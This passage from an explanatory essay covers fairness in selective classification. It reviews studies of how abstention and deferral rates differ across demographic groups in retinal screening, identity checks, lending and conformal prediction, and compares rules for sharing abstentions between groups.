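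In 2025, Rudnicka, Shakespeare and colleagues published the largest comparison of commercial systems, *Automated retinal image analysis systems to triage for grading of diabetic retinopathy*, which covered eight products and images from 201,438 screening visits in north-east London. They counted a result as positive if the software detected disease, could not assess the image or failed technically, since all three would send the images to a human grader. Abstentions are therefore counted together with false alarms. The table shows how often each product flagged patients who, according to the final human grade, had no disease that needed referral.

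| Product | White | Black | South Asian | Aged 30–44 | Aged 75 and over |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DRISTi | 54.4% | 37.8% | 38.5% | 25.4% | 66.4% |
| EyeArt | 35.8% | 48.1% | 39.7% | 32.4% | 56.2% |
| Eyecheckup | 62.4% | 56.7% | 60.3% | 53.2% | 68.1% |
| MONA | 10.0% | 16.3% | 15.1% | 11.4% | 16.9% |
| NEC | 70.5% | 69.3% | 68.9% | 66.3% | 77.5% |
| OphtAI | 25.2% | 26.7% | 25.5% | 20.1% | 35.8% |
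| Remidio | 17.2% | 21.8% | 19.7% | 13.5% | 28.3% |
| Retmarker | 32.5% | 23.6% | 19.4% | 17.3% | 40.4% |

Every product flagged the oldest patients more often than those aged 30 to 44, but the products shared no common pattern by ethnicity. DRISTi and Remidio detected almost the same share of the disease that needed referral (87.2% and 87.0%), yet DRISTi flagged White patients most often and Remidio flagged them least. The figures are not adjusted for age, which may explain part of the difference within each product but cannot explain why the two products showed opposite patterns in the same patients. A screening service that changes supplier should therefore measure again which groups are flagged most often.

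The London data also suggest that the software abstained too rarely. Detection rates for all eight products fell when the calculation included patients whose images human graders had found ungradable. For MONA, the rate among patients aged 75 and over fell from 76.2% to 59.1%. Software that classified those images as unreadable would have flagged them, so it must have cleared many of them. Performance was better on gradable images, where all eight products detected at least 95.8% of the most advanced disease, usually with small differences between groups.

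### Maths students and identity checks

A model can abstain at similar rates across one set of groups and at different rates across another. *Knowing When to Defer* (Mitton, Bhattacharyya and colleagues, 2025) tested three models that predict whether a student will answer the next maths question correctly. Each model abstained on the 20% of predictions it was least sure of. The abstention rate was nearly even by gender, at 19–22%, but was 15–18% for students in Years 5 to 8 and 22–29% for those in Years 9 to 11.

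Mitton and colleagues think the difference probably arises because older students face harder questions, and they do not regard it as unfair. There is some reason to doubt this explanation, because in their own analysis question difficulty explained at most 1.5% of the variation in the part of the models' uncertainty that comes from gaps in what they have learned. Error rates for each year group would help settle the matter.

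Mitton and colleagues also found that the weakest quarter of students received the fewest abstentions, about 16–17%, and took this as evidence that the models do not simply hand such students to a teacher. But the models often predict failure with great confidence on hard questions, and they may rarely abstain on weak students because they are just as confident that those students will fail. Mitton and colleagues warn that confident predictions of failure could harm particular students. All of these results come from logged answers, not from a classroom in which teachers acted on the predictions.

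Remote identity checks offer a comparison, although the available figures are for false rejections, which are wrong answers rather than abstentions. In *A large-scale study of performance and equity of commercial remote identity verification*, Fatima, Schuckers and colleagues (2024) had 3,991 people in the US photograph an identity document and themselves using five vendors' products. The products' false rejection rates ranged from 10.5% to 53.1%. One vendor's product rejected Black participants and people with darker skin at a higher rate than participants overall, while another's rejected Asian American and Pacific Islander participants at a lower rate.

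Fatima and colleagues called a product equitable if every group's rejection rate fell within a margin of error around the overall rate. For the best product, that margin ran from 6% to 15%. One group's rejection rate could have been twice another's and the product would still have passed, so "equitable" here means only that chance could explain the differences. The lender has the same problem with small groups. With 2,000 applications a week, B's abstention rate varies by chance by about two points either way. For a group with 40 applications and the same underlying rate, the variation would be about 13 points either way.

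### Why one threshold treats groups differently

The founding study of this problem is *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups*, by Jones, Sagawa and colleagues (2020). They used five datasets in which a misleading cue often accompanies the right answer. For example, doctors commonly treat fluid around the lungs with a chest tube, so a model that reads X-rays can learn to look for the tube. It then does badly on patients who have fluid but no tube, who may not have had any treatment.

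Jones and colleagues divided each dataset into groups by the correct answer and the cue. They then raised the confidence threshold and tracked the group that had started with the lowest accuracy. Average accuracy rose on all five datasets, but accuracy in that group often did not improve.

| Dataset | Task | Misleading cue | Worst group's accuracy as abstentions increased |
|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | Hair colour in photographs | Gender | Fell |
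| Waterbirds | Waterbird or landbird | Water or land in the background | Rose at some points, fell at others |
| CheXpert-device | Fluid around the lungs | A support device | Rose at some points, fell at others |
| CivilComments | Toxic comments | A mention of Christianity | Rose at some points, fell at others |
| MultiNLI | How one sentence bears on another | Negation words | Rose slowly |

On MultiNLI, the worst group's accuracy rose from 65% with no abstentions to 75% when the model answered half the cases. The next-worst group's accuracy rose from 77% to 95% over the same range, so the gap between the two groups grew from 12 points to 20.

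The explanation lies in how a group's right and wrong answers are spread over the confidence scale. Jones and colleagues give each case a margin, which equals the model's confidence if it is right and minus its confidence if it is wrong. They measure confidence on a scale where zero means a coin toss. Confident correct answers therefore lie far to the right of zero, confident mistakes lie far to the left, and doubtful cases of both kinds lie near the middle. A threshold t removes everything between −t and t. If F(x) is the share of a group's cases with a margin of x or less, the accuracy on what remains is

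(1 − F(t)) ÷ (F(−t) + 1 − F(t)).

The numerator is the share of confident correct answers, and the denominator adds the confident mistakes. In a group the model handles well, most cases lie well to the right of zero. Raising the threshold then removes a larger proportion of the mistakes than of the correct answers, so accuracy rises. In a badly served group, the distribution lies further left, with many confident mistakes that the threshold does not remove.

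Jones and colleagues prove a result for symmetric distributions in a broad family that includes the bell curve. Raising the threshold never lowers accuracy for a group if the model is right on at least half of the group's cases without abstaining, and never improves it if the model is right on fewer than half. The worst group in CelebA started below 50%, which fits its decline.

Abstention can lower accuracy for a group with a lopsided distribution even if its accuracy starts out higher. Suppose a model is right about 60 of the 100 people in a group. It abstains on 50 of them, withholding 35 correct answers, and is right about 25 of the 50 it still decides. Its accuracy falls from 60% to 50% because, within this group, it was right more often when it was unsure (70%) than when it was confident (50%). If the group is a small part of the population, overall accuracy may still improve, and anyone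 who looks only at the average will miss the group's loss.

Doku (2026) states in *The Confidence Gate Theorem* that raising a threshold never lowers accuracy if, and only if, the model is right no more often on cases in any confidence band than on cases above it. An institution can check this within each group using past cases. The lender passes a rough version of the test at its present threshold. The model would be right on 70% of group A's withheld cases and 96% of its decided cases, and on 64% and 92% for group B. The lender would still have to check the confidence bands above 80% before raising the threshold.

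### How much of the lender's gap comes from B's higher error rate

B's applications are harder for the model, so B would receive more abstentions than A even if the system ignored group membership. Jones and colleagues devised a benchmark for calculating how many more. It withholds the same total numbers of correct answers and errors as the actual system, but withholds the same share of each from every group. Nobody could deploy it, because it requires knowing in advance which answers are right.

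The lender withholds 9.6% of the model's correct answers (880 of 9,172) and 50.7% of its errors (420 of 828). Applying those shares to each group gives the following result.

| | Group A, actual | Group A, benchmark | Group B, actual | Group B, benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Withheld cases | 800 | 985 | 500 | 315 |
| Abstention rate | 10% | 12.3% | 25% | 15.8% |
| Needless abstentions | 560 | 717 | 320 | 163 |
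| Selective error | 4% | 3.7% | 8% | 8.8% |

B's higher error rate thus accounts for 315 of its 500 abstentions. The other 185 arise because the model assigns lower confidence to B's cases than to A's, even when its predictions are correct. These are about 157 needless abstentions and 28 caught errors. They mean more waits for B, but they lower its selective error from 8.8% to 8%.

By contrast, the models that Jones and colleagues tested made substantially more errors than the benchmark on the worst groups, because they were too confident about those groups and abstained on the wrong cases. Jones and colleagues also prove that, when the model is right more than half the time in every group, the least accurate group can match the benchmark only if it has proportionally more borderline cases. Without abstention, B's error rate is 2.3 times A's, so B needs at least 2.3 times A's share of borderline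 cases. When a group starts with lower accuracy, some inequality in abstentions may therefore be needed to stop the gap in errors from widening.

It is better to prevent the group's accuracy from being lower before the model abstains at all. When Jones and colleagues trained models to perform as well as possible on the worst-performing group, instead of on average, accuracy was much more even across groups before any abstentions and rose in every group as abstentions increased. The method requires group labels for the training data, which many institutions do not have.

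### Tests on vision-language models

More recent models that match images with text also abstain unevenly. Sahoo and colleagues tested two versions of CLIP and one of SigLIP on the Waterbirds photographs. They measured confidence by how far the top answer led the second, and set one threshold meant to let each model answer 80% of the images. The coverage gaps were 13.3, 22.0 and 15.6 points. When the researchers put the same birds on different backgrounds, the confidence scores changed, so an unusual background can push a bird below the threshold.

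A second confidence score, based only on the strength of the match with the top answer, cut the gaps to between 4.0 and 6.2 points but raised the overall error rate by 1.5 to 2.3 points. On NICO++, a set of pictures from 60 categories in six kinds of setting, the first score produced gaps of 6.1 to 9.6 points. The second score barely changed the gap for one model and narrowed it by 2.6 and 4.3 points for the others, but it raised the error rate in the worst setting by 5.4 to 6.6 points. So a score that spreads abstentions more evenly on one dataset may be a poor choice on another.

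Sahoo and colleagues also compared the second score with adding random noise to the first. Noise evens out abstentions, since a purely random score would give every group the same abstention rate, but it also stops the system from finding its likely errors. For one of the three models on NICO++, the second score was no better than noise. A lender considering a change to its confidence score could use the same comparison to check that it is not just making abstention more arbitrary.

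They also prove that groups have equal coverage at every threshold only if their confidence scores have the same distribution. Abstention rates that are equal at a confidence threshold of 80% may therefore differ at 85%, so the lender should measure the gap again whenever it changes the threshold.

The three models are several years old, so these gaps may differ in size in today's far stronger models. *VISTA* (2026) found that refusals can also be uneven. Two vision-language models refused questions about people from some ethnic groups more often than others, though apparently because of policy rules and not uncertainty.

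### Causes that the lender can correct

The five sources of error that Rabanser and Papernot identified help sort the possible causes of the lender's gap. The researchers prove that the shortfall from perfect abstention is at most the sum of the five, and only one of them, noise in the outcomes themselves, cannot be reduced. Their bound describes a whole population, but an institution can examine the same sources within each group. It should not expect to find each source's exact share of the gap, because the sources overlap and a more capable model, for example, often ranks cases better too.

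**Poor calibration within a group** is the easiest cause to look for. The lender can take the B applicants to whom the model gave 75–80% confidence and check how often it was right. If the answer is 88%, the model is underconfident about B's cases, and the threshold is delaying applicants who should get an automated decision. Rescaling everyone's scores together keeps applicants in the same order, but rescaling B's separately would change where they rank against other applicants, and so change who waits. If the model is instead overconfident about a group, as it was with the worst groups in the Jones study, better calibration will increase that group's abstentions.

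**Thin data** lowers confidence even when a group's record is good. Suppose a model estimates repayment by Laplace's rule, which adds one imaginary repayment and one imaginary default to the record. If 857 of 1,000 similar borrowers repaid, the estimate is 86% and the system approves. If six of seven repaid, the same proportion, the estimate is 78% and the system abstains. *Towards Provably Fair Machine Learning* (2026) argues in general terms that a confidence threshold leads to abstention most often on the smallest subgroups, because minorities supply fewer records. Sargeant and colleagues likewise call abstention "far from a neutral fix" because uncertainty is concentrated in under-represented groups. The lender can test for this cause by training the model on increasing numbers of B's records and checking whether the gap shrinks. However, some models become confidently wrong when data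 is thin, and the abstention rate does not reveal this.

Bad image capture made a large difference to how many patients had ungradable images in the programme that Bursell and colleagues studied. Readers could not grade the images of 18.8% of patients photographed with the older type of camera, compared with 2.7% of those photographed with a newer, wide-field one. Clinics did not receive the new cameras at random, so the camera may not explain the whole difference. The programme kept the older type partly because it is cheap and portable enough for small, remote clinics, whose patients therefore had the camera with the higher failure rate. The photographers' experience also matters. Clinics east of the Mississippi, where photographers were less experienced, had an ungradable rate of 21.0%, compared with 13.7% overall.

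Simple changes of procedure can help. In a US study covered by Tran and colleagues, primary-care staff, most of whom had never taken retinal photographs, got usable images from 90% of patients at the first attempt. With drops to widen the pupils of those who needed them, the figure rose to 97%, close to the 98% at specialist eye clinics. For the lender, the equivalent of a bad photograph is an incomplete file or a badly scanned payslip. To look for such problems, the lender could compare abstention rates within group B between branches, or between paper and online applications.

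If the lender trains the same kind of model five times from different random starting points, all five may be about equally accurate overall yet unsure about different people. Whether an applicant has to wait then depends partly on which version the lender happened to install. Averaging several models reduces this effect and can reorder the cases. In Rabanser and Papernot's image tests, averaging five networks narrowed the selective-classification gap more than the other methods they compared, but they did not test whether it also evens out abstentions between groups. The lender could find out by retraining its model several times and counting how many B applicants move in or out of the withheld pile.

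**Changed conditions** are harder to correct. Doku distinguishes uncertainty caused by missing data, such as a customer's short history, from uncertainty caused by changed conditions. In tests on film ratings, online shopping and hospital records, raising the threshold reliably helped with the first kind. When film tastes had changed over time, abstaining based on the number of past ratings worked no better than abstaining at random. Signals that accounted for recent behaviour or disagreement between models did better but did not fully solve the problem. If the kind of work B's applicants do has changed since the lender collected its data, a long record could raise the model's confidence without improving its accuracy.

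### Noise that remains

Some of the gap may remain after every correction. Suppose more people in group B have seasonal jobs, and nothing in their files shows who will find work next winter. Even the best possible model would then place more of B's applicants between 50% and 80% confidence.

The lender can estimate this part only as whatever remains after it has dealt with the other causes. The estimate will tend to be too high because it includes any undiscovered faults. An institution therefore has reason to doubt its own claim that a group is simply harder to predict. Further facts, such as a signed contract for next season, could still settle some cases that look like noise.

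## Choosing a rule for sharing abstentions between groups

Even after the lender has corrected every fault it can find, group B's applications may still be harder to predict than group A's. The lender then has to decide how to share the abstentions that remain. It could follow any of five rules:

1. One threshold for all: the system abstains below 80% confidence, whichever group the applicant belongs to.
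2. Equal abstention rates: the system withholds the same share of each group's cases.
3. Equal selective error: among the cases it decides, the system is wrong equally often in each group.
4. Equal needless abstention: of the people whose cases the system would have got right, the same share in each group has to wait.
5. No harm: no group has a higher error rate among its decided cases than it would have had if the system had decided everything.

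### How the rules conflict

Suppose the model is wrong on 15% of cases just above the 80% threshold in both groups, and on 28% of B cases just below it. The table shows the weekly results of four of the rules at these error rates. Needless abstentions are given as a share of the cases the model would have got right. The cost is again 10 for each automated error and 2 for each deferral, assuming somebody reviews every withheld file.

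| Rule | Withheld, A | Withheld, B | Selective error, A | Selective error, B | Needless, A | Needless, B | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One threshold | 800 (10%) | 500 (25%) | 4% | 8% | 7.5% | 18.8% | 6,680 |
| Equal abstention rates | 1,040 (13%) | 260 (13%) | 3.6% | 10.7% | 10.2% | 8.6% | 6,990 |
| Equal selective error | 800 (10%) | 1,045 (52%) | 4% | 4% | 7.5% | 46% | 6,950 |
| Equal needless abstention | 985 (12%) | 282 (14%) | 3.7% | 10.5% | 9.6% | 9.6% | 6,950 |

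Using one threshold for both groups gives the lowest expected loss, as Chow's rule predicts. It also treats people alike in one sense, because nobody gets an automated decision if the model's estimated chance of error is above 20%. This equal treatment is meaningful only if the model's confidence is equally accurate for both groups. However, B's applicants wait far more often under this rule.

Equal abstention rates spread the waiting evenly, and anyone with the system's log can check them. To equalize the rates, the lender moves 240 reviews a week from B files, where the model is wrong 28% of the time, to A files, where it is wrong 15% of the time. The reviewers do the same amount of work, but the system makes 31 more errors a week. Counting the reviewers' own mistakes, group B receives 213 wrong decisions a week instead of 170.

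Equal selective error makes an automated answer equally trustworthy whoever receives it. The lender can't achieve this by automating more of group A's decisions, because even if the system decided every A application, its error rate would be only 6.6%, still below B's 8%. The lender has to send about 545 more B applications to reviewers, so more than half of group B waits. Reviewers get 10% of files wrong, so these extra reviews prevent only 27 wrong decisions, about one for every 20 extra people who wait. The true number of extra reviews would probably be higher, because errors become rarer as the threshold rises.

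Equal needless abstention addresses the complaint of someone who would have received the right decision immediately if the system had not abstained. For this lender, the result is similar to that of equal abstention rates, and B's selective error rises to 10.5%.

The no-harm rule can't be used to choose between the others, because every row of the table improves on the error rates without abstention, which would be 6.6% for A and 15% for B. The rule is a minimum standard, and a weak one here, because a lender could raise B's selective error from 8% to 10.7% and still pass.

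Moving the thresholds cannot reduce both B's waiting and B's errors. Only a better model, better information or better reviewers could do that.

### Deferring cases to even out errors

Several algorithms take fairness into account when choosing which cases to abstain on. People commonly judge a lending model by four figures: the share of its approvals that are right, the share of its denials that are right, the share of defaulters it approves and the share of repayers it denies. If two groups repay at different rates, a model that makes mistakes cannot, except in trivial cases, have the same four figures for both. *From Soft Classifiers to Hard Decisions* (Canetti, Cohen and colleagues, 2019) used deferral to get around this limit.

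The method needs scores that are calibrated within each group, so that a score of 90% means the same thing in both. The system can equalize the accuracy of approvals and the accuracy of denials among the decided cases by giving each group its own pair of cut-offs and deferring the cases that fall between them. To equalize the false positive and false negative rates as well, it defers cases at random, at rates that depend on the score and the group, so that the decided cases in each group have the same mix of scores. The decided cases are then statistically alike, and any single cut-off produces the same error rates for both groups.

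For example, take 100 applicants from each group, all with either a 60% or a 90% chance of repaying. In group A, 20 have the lower score and 80 the higher. In group B, the numbers are 40 and 60. The lender could match the two mixes in any of these ways:

| Who waits | Decided in A (60% / 90%) | Decided in B (60% / 90%) |
|---|---|---|
| 25 B applicants with the lower score | 20 / 80 | 15 / 60 |
| 50 A applicants with the higher score | 20 / 30 | 40 / 60 |
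| 20 A applicants with the higher score and 20 B applicants with the lower | 20 / 60 | 20 / 60 |

Canetti and colleagues tried the same three options on data from COMPAS, a tool that scores defendants' risk of reoffending. They deferred only White defendants, only Black defendants, or an equal share of each.

In the last two rows of the table, A applicants are deferred even though the model is 90% sure about them. Canetti and colleagues think that some confident cases have to be deferred to make the four figures match while keeping the deferral rate low. Chance also decides which of two people with the same score has to wait, which would be hard to explain to the person who does. The four figures match only for the cases the model decides. Once reviewers have decided the rest, the same obstacle applies to the process as a whole. Canetti and colleagues suggest that people might still consider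 the procedure fair if the reviewers never made a mistake, even though the four figures would not all match.

### Fixing each group's abstention rate in advance

Schreuder and Chzhen (2021), in *Classification with abstention but without disparities*, let the institution choose each group's abstention rate in advance. Their algorithm then finds the most accurate rule that keeps to those rates and approves the same share of decided cases in every group. This rule has the familiar band of scores in which the system abstains, but each group has its own band. The equal-approval requirement determines the middle of each band, and the two requirements together determine its width.

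The institution takes the scores from its existing model, collects a fresh sample of cases from each group, and solves an optimization problem to find the bands. It doesn't need to know how those cases turned out. This would suit the lender, which never learns whether rejected applicants would have repaid. With enough cases, the abstention and approval rates will be close to their targets even if the model is poor, though its errors remain a problem.

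Users can also set the method to send a larger share of a disadvantaged group's cases to human review. Schreuder and Chzhen assume that reviewers will treat the withheld cases accurately and fairly, and warn that users should check this.

An approval rate that counts only decided cases can mislead, because it can rise without any more people being approved. *Fair Classifiers that Abstain without Harm* (2024) gives the example of a group in which the model approves 30% of people. If the system abstains on 10% of the group, all of whom it would have denied, the approval rate among decided cases rises to 33%. The paper therefore measures approvals as a share of the whole group.

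### Abstaining without making any group worse off

*Fair Classifiers that Abstain without Harm* also turns the no-harm rule into an algorithm. It works in two stages:

1. For every past case, a solver chooses whether to keep the model's answer, withhold it or reverse it. It looks for the fewest errors, subject to limits on the gap between groups, on each group's abstention rate and on each group's error rate, which may not exceed the original model's.
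2. The solver needs to know the right answers, and these are not available for new cases. The developers therefore train two further models to imitate its choices, one for withholding and one for reversing.

The amount of abstention that this requires depends on what the institution wants to equalize. Suppose it wants similar approval rates. Let g be the gap between the groups in the share of people who are qualified, ε the gap in approval rates that the institution will accept, e₁ the model's original error rate for the better-qualified group and e₂ its rate for the other. The system must be allowed to withhold at least this share of the better-qualified group:

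1 − (1 + ε + e₂ − g) ÷ (1 − e₁).

When the groups have a 30-point gap in qualifications and the model makes 10% errors in both, the minimum abstention rate is 5.6% if the institution accepts a 5-point gap in approval rates. If it accepts a 10-point gap, it needs no abstentions. A more accurate model needs more abstentions. With 5% errors in both groups and the same accepted gap of 5 points, the minimum rises to 16%. The no-harm rule allows only as many errors as the original model made, so a more accurate model leaves fewer errors that the system can use to bring approval rates closer together.

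Under this formula, the people who wait come from the better-qualified group, because withholding some of their approvals narrows the gap in approval rates without adding errors. No one in the less qualified group needs to wait. Also requiring equal abstention rates makes the system less accurate overall. If the institution instead wants equal approval rates only among qualified people, the solver can always find a solution by reversing answers, even with no abstentions.

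Reversing answers is the most troubling part of the method. In one of the paper's examples, the model approves 30% of one group and 70% of the other, and the system may withhold only 10% of cases. To bring the rates within 10 points of each other, the system withholds 10% of the higher group and changes another 20% from approval to denial. A lender would find it very hard to justify those reversals to the applicants.

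The no-harm guarantee holds for the past cases the solver worked on. It can fail on new ones because the imitating models reproduced only 76% to 98% of the solver's choices in training. Accuracy on new cases sometimes fell slightly below the original model's. "No harm" also refers only to accuracy, so a group that waits much longer than before still counts as unharmed.

### Abstaining only when the data rule out both answers

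*Towards Provably Fair Machine Learning* rejects the confidence threshold. Its classifier groups people whose recorded details are identical, then tests, for each group and the broader groups that contain it, whether the past data are statistically consistent with giving everyone the same answer. If one answer passes, everyone in the group gets it. If the data rule out both answers, the system abstains.

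Suppose 100 people have identical files and exactly 50 repaid. The lender has plenty of evidence, and it shows that predicting either repayment or default would be wrong for about half of the people with that file. A new applicant with the same file therefore gets no automated decision.

In a standard dataset on American incomes, 37% of non-white people belong to groups of 25 or fewer identical records, compared with 9% of white people. A confidence threshold would tend to withhold decisions in many of these cases, but the new method uses data from broader groups. If only three past borrowers match a seasonal worker exactly, the system can use the record of seasonal workers in general, or of everyone with a similar income.

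On three datasets, the method was more accurate than the comparison models on the groups for which it gave an answer. Part of that advantage may come from skipping hard cases, because the comparison leaves out those on which it abstained. Relying on broader groups spares the applicant a wait, but it increases the risk that concerned Cen and Raghavan, since a rule that fits seasonal workers in general may not fit this one.

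### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction is a way of turning a model's scores into sets of answers with a guaranteed success rate. The model might return "will repay", "will default" or both. If it returns both, it cannot choose between them at the required level of certainty, and the natural response is to defer the case. Tasar (2025), in *The Coverage-Deferral Trade-Off*, describes the most common version, which works as follows:

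1. Set aside some past cases that the model has not seen and whose outcomes are known.
2. Give each one a score equal to 1 minus the probability that the model gave to the true outcome. A high score means that the model was badly surprised.
3. Choose a target, such as 90%, and find the cut-off that about 90% of the scores do not exceed. With 999 cases, this is the 900th smallest score.
4. For a new case, include every answer whose own score is no higher than the cut-off.

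If new cases resemble the ones set aside, the sets will contain the right answer at least 90% of the time on average, however good or bad the model is. A poor model produces more sets with both answers.

In conformal prediction, "coverage" means the share of cases whose prediction set contains the right answer, not the share the system decides. The lender's 80% threshold is the same as a conformal cut-off of 0.8, which includes any answer with a probability of at least 20%. A withheld case has both possible answers in its set, so the set always contains the right one. Only the 408 errors among the decided cases therefore count as failures, and conformal coverage is 95.9%, although the system decides only 87% of cases.

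Conformal coverage is 96.4% for group A and 94% for group B. Gao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *On the Burden of Achieving Fairness in Conformal Prediction*, prove that under a shared cut-off, coverage above the average in any group must be balanced by coverage below it in others, weighted by group size. Group A is about half a point above the lender's average and group B is nearly two points below, and these differences balance because A has four times as many people.

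A standard remedy, called Mondrian conformal prediction, is to repeat the procedure separately for each group, so that each has its own cut-off and guarantee. To bring group B up to 95.9%, the lender would have to prevent 38 more errors. If the model is wrong on 15% of the extra cases withheld, that takes about 256 more abstentions, and B's abstention rate rises from 25% to 38%. Group A now has more coverage than it needs, so its abstention rate falls. Equal conformal coverage therefore widens the gap between the groups in the share of applicants who wait for a decision.

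*Target leakage, not model class, explains reported accuracy in survey-based cardiovascular screening* (2026) shows why an institution might want separate cut-offs for each group, and the drawbacks of using them. With a shared cut-off and a target of 90%, conformal coverage was 99% for adults under 40 but 82% for those aged 60 and over, who were at the highest risk. The system deferred 59% of the older group, and 44% of the single answers it gave the rest were wrong. Separate cut-offs brought every group to 90% coverage but raised the older group's deferral rate to 71%. Of the 29% who still got a single answer, about a third got a wrong one (10% of the whole group), because a guarantee on conformal coverage does not limit selective error to the same rate.

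With separate cut-offs, the model was so accurate for the youngest adults that their cut-off became very strict, and in 9.5% of cases neither answer met it. The set was then empty and the system abstained, even though these people were at low risk. Keeping the shared cut-off for this group and using separate ones for the other groups gave better results than using shared or separate cut-offs for everyone, under every weighting of costs the study tried.

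### Tasar's simulations

Tasar compared shared and separate cut-offs on six public datasets, with five types of model and 100 random splits of the data. The target was 90%. The table gives the difference between two groups in conformal coverage and in the share of cases deferred.

| Dataset | Coverage gap, shared | Coverage gap, separate | Deferral gap, shared | Deferral gap, separate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
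| ACS Income | 0.008 | 0.008 | 0.034 | 0.054 |
| Adult (income) | 0.050 | 0.012 | 0.051 | 0.129 |
| Bank Marketing | 0.020 | 0.011 | 0.000 | 0.030 |
| COMPAS | 0.018 | 0.033 | 0.057 | 0.108 |
| German Credit | 0.035 | 0.057 | 0.061 | 0.247 |
| Taiwan Credit | 0.011 | 0.013 | 0.034 | 0.077 |

With separate cut-offs, the deferral gap grew in all six rows. Tasar reports that on average it rose from 0.052 to 0.125, while the coverage gap fell from 0.032 to 0.023. Those averages are not the plain means of the six rows, which rose from 0.040 to 0.108 for deferral and fell from 0.024 to 0.022 for coverage. By the plain means, separate cut-offs more than doubled the deferral gap and barely reduced the coverage gap.

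The coverage gap grew in the COMPAS, German Credit and Taiwan Credit datasets. Calibrating each group separately guarantees each at least 90% coverage, but with few calibration cases, one group can exceed 90% by more than another. The result was worst in German Credit, the smallest dataset, where the system deferred 39% of one group and 14% of the other, and coverage was less equal than before. Tasar recommends at least 50 calibration cases per group.

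A compromise is to set each group's cut-off partway between the shared cut-off and the group's own. The deferral gap grows steadily as the groups' cut-offs move apart, and Tasar found no setting that minimized both gaps. The formal guarantee applies only when the cut-offs are fully shared or fully group-specific.

### Whether the conflict is unavoidable

Tasar also claims to prove that equal conformal coverage and equal deferral rates are incompatible when the groups have different base rates, such as different repayment rates. The result applies to yes-or-no predictions and to methods like the one above, which apply a cut-off to a score that falls as the model's confidence rises. It also assumes that the groups have broadly comparable distributions of model scores. In the six datasets, the ratio between the two groups' densities at a given score ranged from 0.62 to 1.84.

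These conditions are not sufficient. Here is a counterexample with 100 people in each of two groups, whose scores are mirror images:

| Chance of repaying | 10% | 40% | 60% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People in the first group | 24 | 20 | 20 | 36 |
| People in the second group | 36 | 20 | 20 | 24 |

The base rates differ, since about 55% of the first group will repay and 45% of the second. The ratios between the groups at each score run from 0.67 to 1.5, well within the range that Tasar measured. But the model's confidence has the same distribution in both groups. Calibrating each group separately with a target of 90% gives both a cut-off of 0.6. In each group, the system defers the 40 people in the middle and decides the other 60, with six errors. Conformal coverage is 94% and the deferral rate is 40% in both.

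The argument depends on one group needing a looser cut-off than the other, which a difference in base rates does not guarantee. Gao and colleagues prove a sounder version, in which equal coverage leads to unequal average set sizes if the group that needs a looser cut-off already has larger sets when both groups use the same one. For yes-or-no predictions without empty sets, the average set size is 1 plus the abstention rate, so the result applies to abstention too. The lender meets this condition because B needs a looser cut-off to reach A's coverage and already has more sets containing both answers. The lender therefore can't equalize both conformal coverage and abstention rates by adjusting cut-offs.

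A proven conflict between equalizing coverage and equalizing set size may still be too small to matter. When Gao and colleagues classified biographies by profession, coverage and set size for men and women typically changed by around half a percentage point or less. With photographs grouped by the subject's age, equalizing coverage typically changed a group's average set size by 0.17 answers. An institution should measure the trade-off on its own cases before spending much effort on it.

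### What happened when people used the sets

In *Conformal Prediction Sets Can Cause Disparate Impact*, Cresswell, Kumar and colleagues (2024) tested whether equal coverage leads to fairer decisions. They recruited 600 people for three tasks: naming someone's occupation from a photograph shown for one second, naming it from a short biography, and recognizing the emotion in a recorded voice. Some participants worked unaided, while others saw a set of likely answers from a model. These sets were built with a shared cut-off, with a separate cut-off for each group, or by a third method that aims for a chosen average set size.

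For each group of people shown in the tasks, the researchers calculated how much the sets improved the odds of a right answer. They then divided the largest improvement by the smallest. A ratio of 1 means the sets helped every group equally.

| Task | Groups compared by | Shared cut-off | Separate cut-offs | Chosen average size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs | Age | 1.26 | 1.51 | 1.11 |
| Biographies | Gender | 1.12 | 1.33 | 1.34 |
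| Voices | Gender | 1.01 | 1.28 | 1.02 |

Equalizing coverage made the help less equal in all three tasks. In the photograph task, separate cut-offs raised the odds of a right answer by 37% for younger people and lowered them by 9% for older people, though the drop was not statistically significant. The researchers suggest that some groups are harder for the model, so it needs longer lists of answers to reach the same coverage for them, and long lists are not much use. In the photograph task, separate cut-offs increased the largest difference in average list length between age groups from 0.75 answers to 3.16.

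Cresswell and colleagues recommend equalizing the size of the sets instead. Their results mostly support this, except for the biographies, where the third method gave men and women sets of almost identical size but the ratio was still 1.34, as high as with separate cut-offs. Similar set sizes seem to help, but they don't seem to be enough on their own.

Participants in these experiments decided every case and used the sets as advice, so the experiments are closer to selective friction than to deferral. The results are most useful to the lender for deciding what to show its reviewers. In a yes-or-no decision, a reviewer who sees a set with both answers learns only that the case is hard. If B's files come with such sets more often, reviewers get less help with them, and the lender cannot assume that a rule designed to protect B will do so.

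### When each rule is defensible

Tasar observes that a higher deferral rate can be a protection, if human review catches mistakes, or a burden, if it mainly brings delay and exposure to a biased reviewer. An institution can tell which it is by working out the condition for restraint for each group. The model is wrong on 28% of the B files just below the lender's threshold. If reviewers are wrong on 10% of them, a review prevents 1.8 units of harm on average and costs 1, so it protects B as long as the wait does the applicant less than 0.8 units of harm. If reviewers are wrong on 20%, a review prevents only 0.8 units and is not worth its cost even when the wait does no harm. Tasar also ran a simulation in which reviewers were right on 85% of one group's cases and 95% of the other's, and separate cut-offs widened the gap in final accuracy by up to 2.2 times.

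Equal selective error is defensible where abstention clearly protects people because errors do serious harm and the alternative is good and quick. Retinal screening can meet this standard. If software gives low-confidence results for more of the older patients' photographs, sending more of them to a human grader is a small burden compared with missing disease that threatens their sight. The lender does not meet the standard, because it would send half of group B into a queue that is already growing.

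Equal abstention rates make sense when having a decision withheld is almost purely a burden. For example, if a benefit office must hold a fixed number of payments for checking, claimants gain nothing from the hold, so there is a case for spreading holds evenly across groups. But if reviews hardly improve decisions, the institution should first ask whether it can withhold fewer cases in every group.

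Equal needless abstention suits cases where delay is the main harm but one group has more errors to catch. The rule allows extra abstentions for that group as long as they catch mistakes. To apply it, the institution must eventually learn the right answer for everyone. A school does when students answer the question that a model tried to predict, but a lender does not learn the right answer for every applicant.

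The approach in *Towards Provably Fair Machine Learning* has strong appeal when waiting could leave people without money for food or rent, since it does not make them wait just because few others resemble them. It is much less suitable for accusing someone of fraud, because a broader group's record is poor evidence against an individual.

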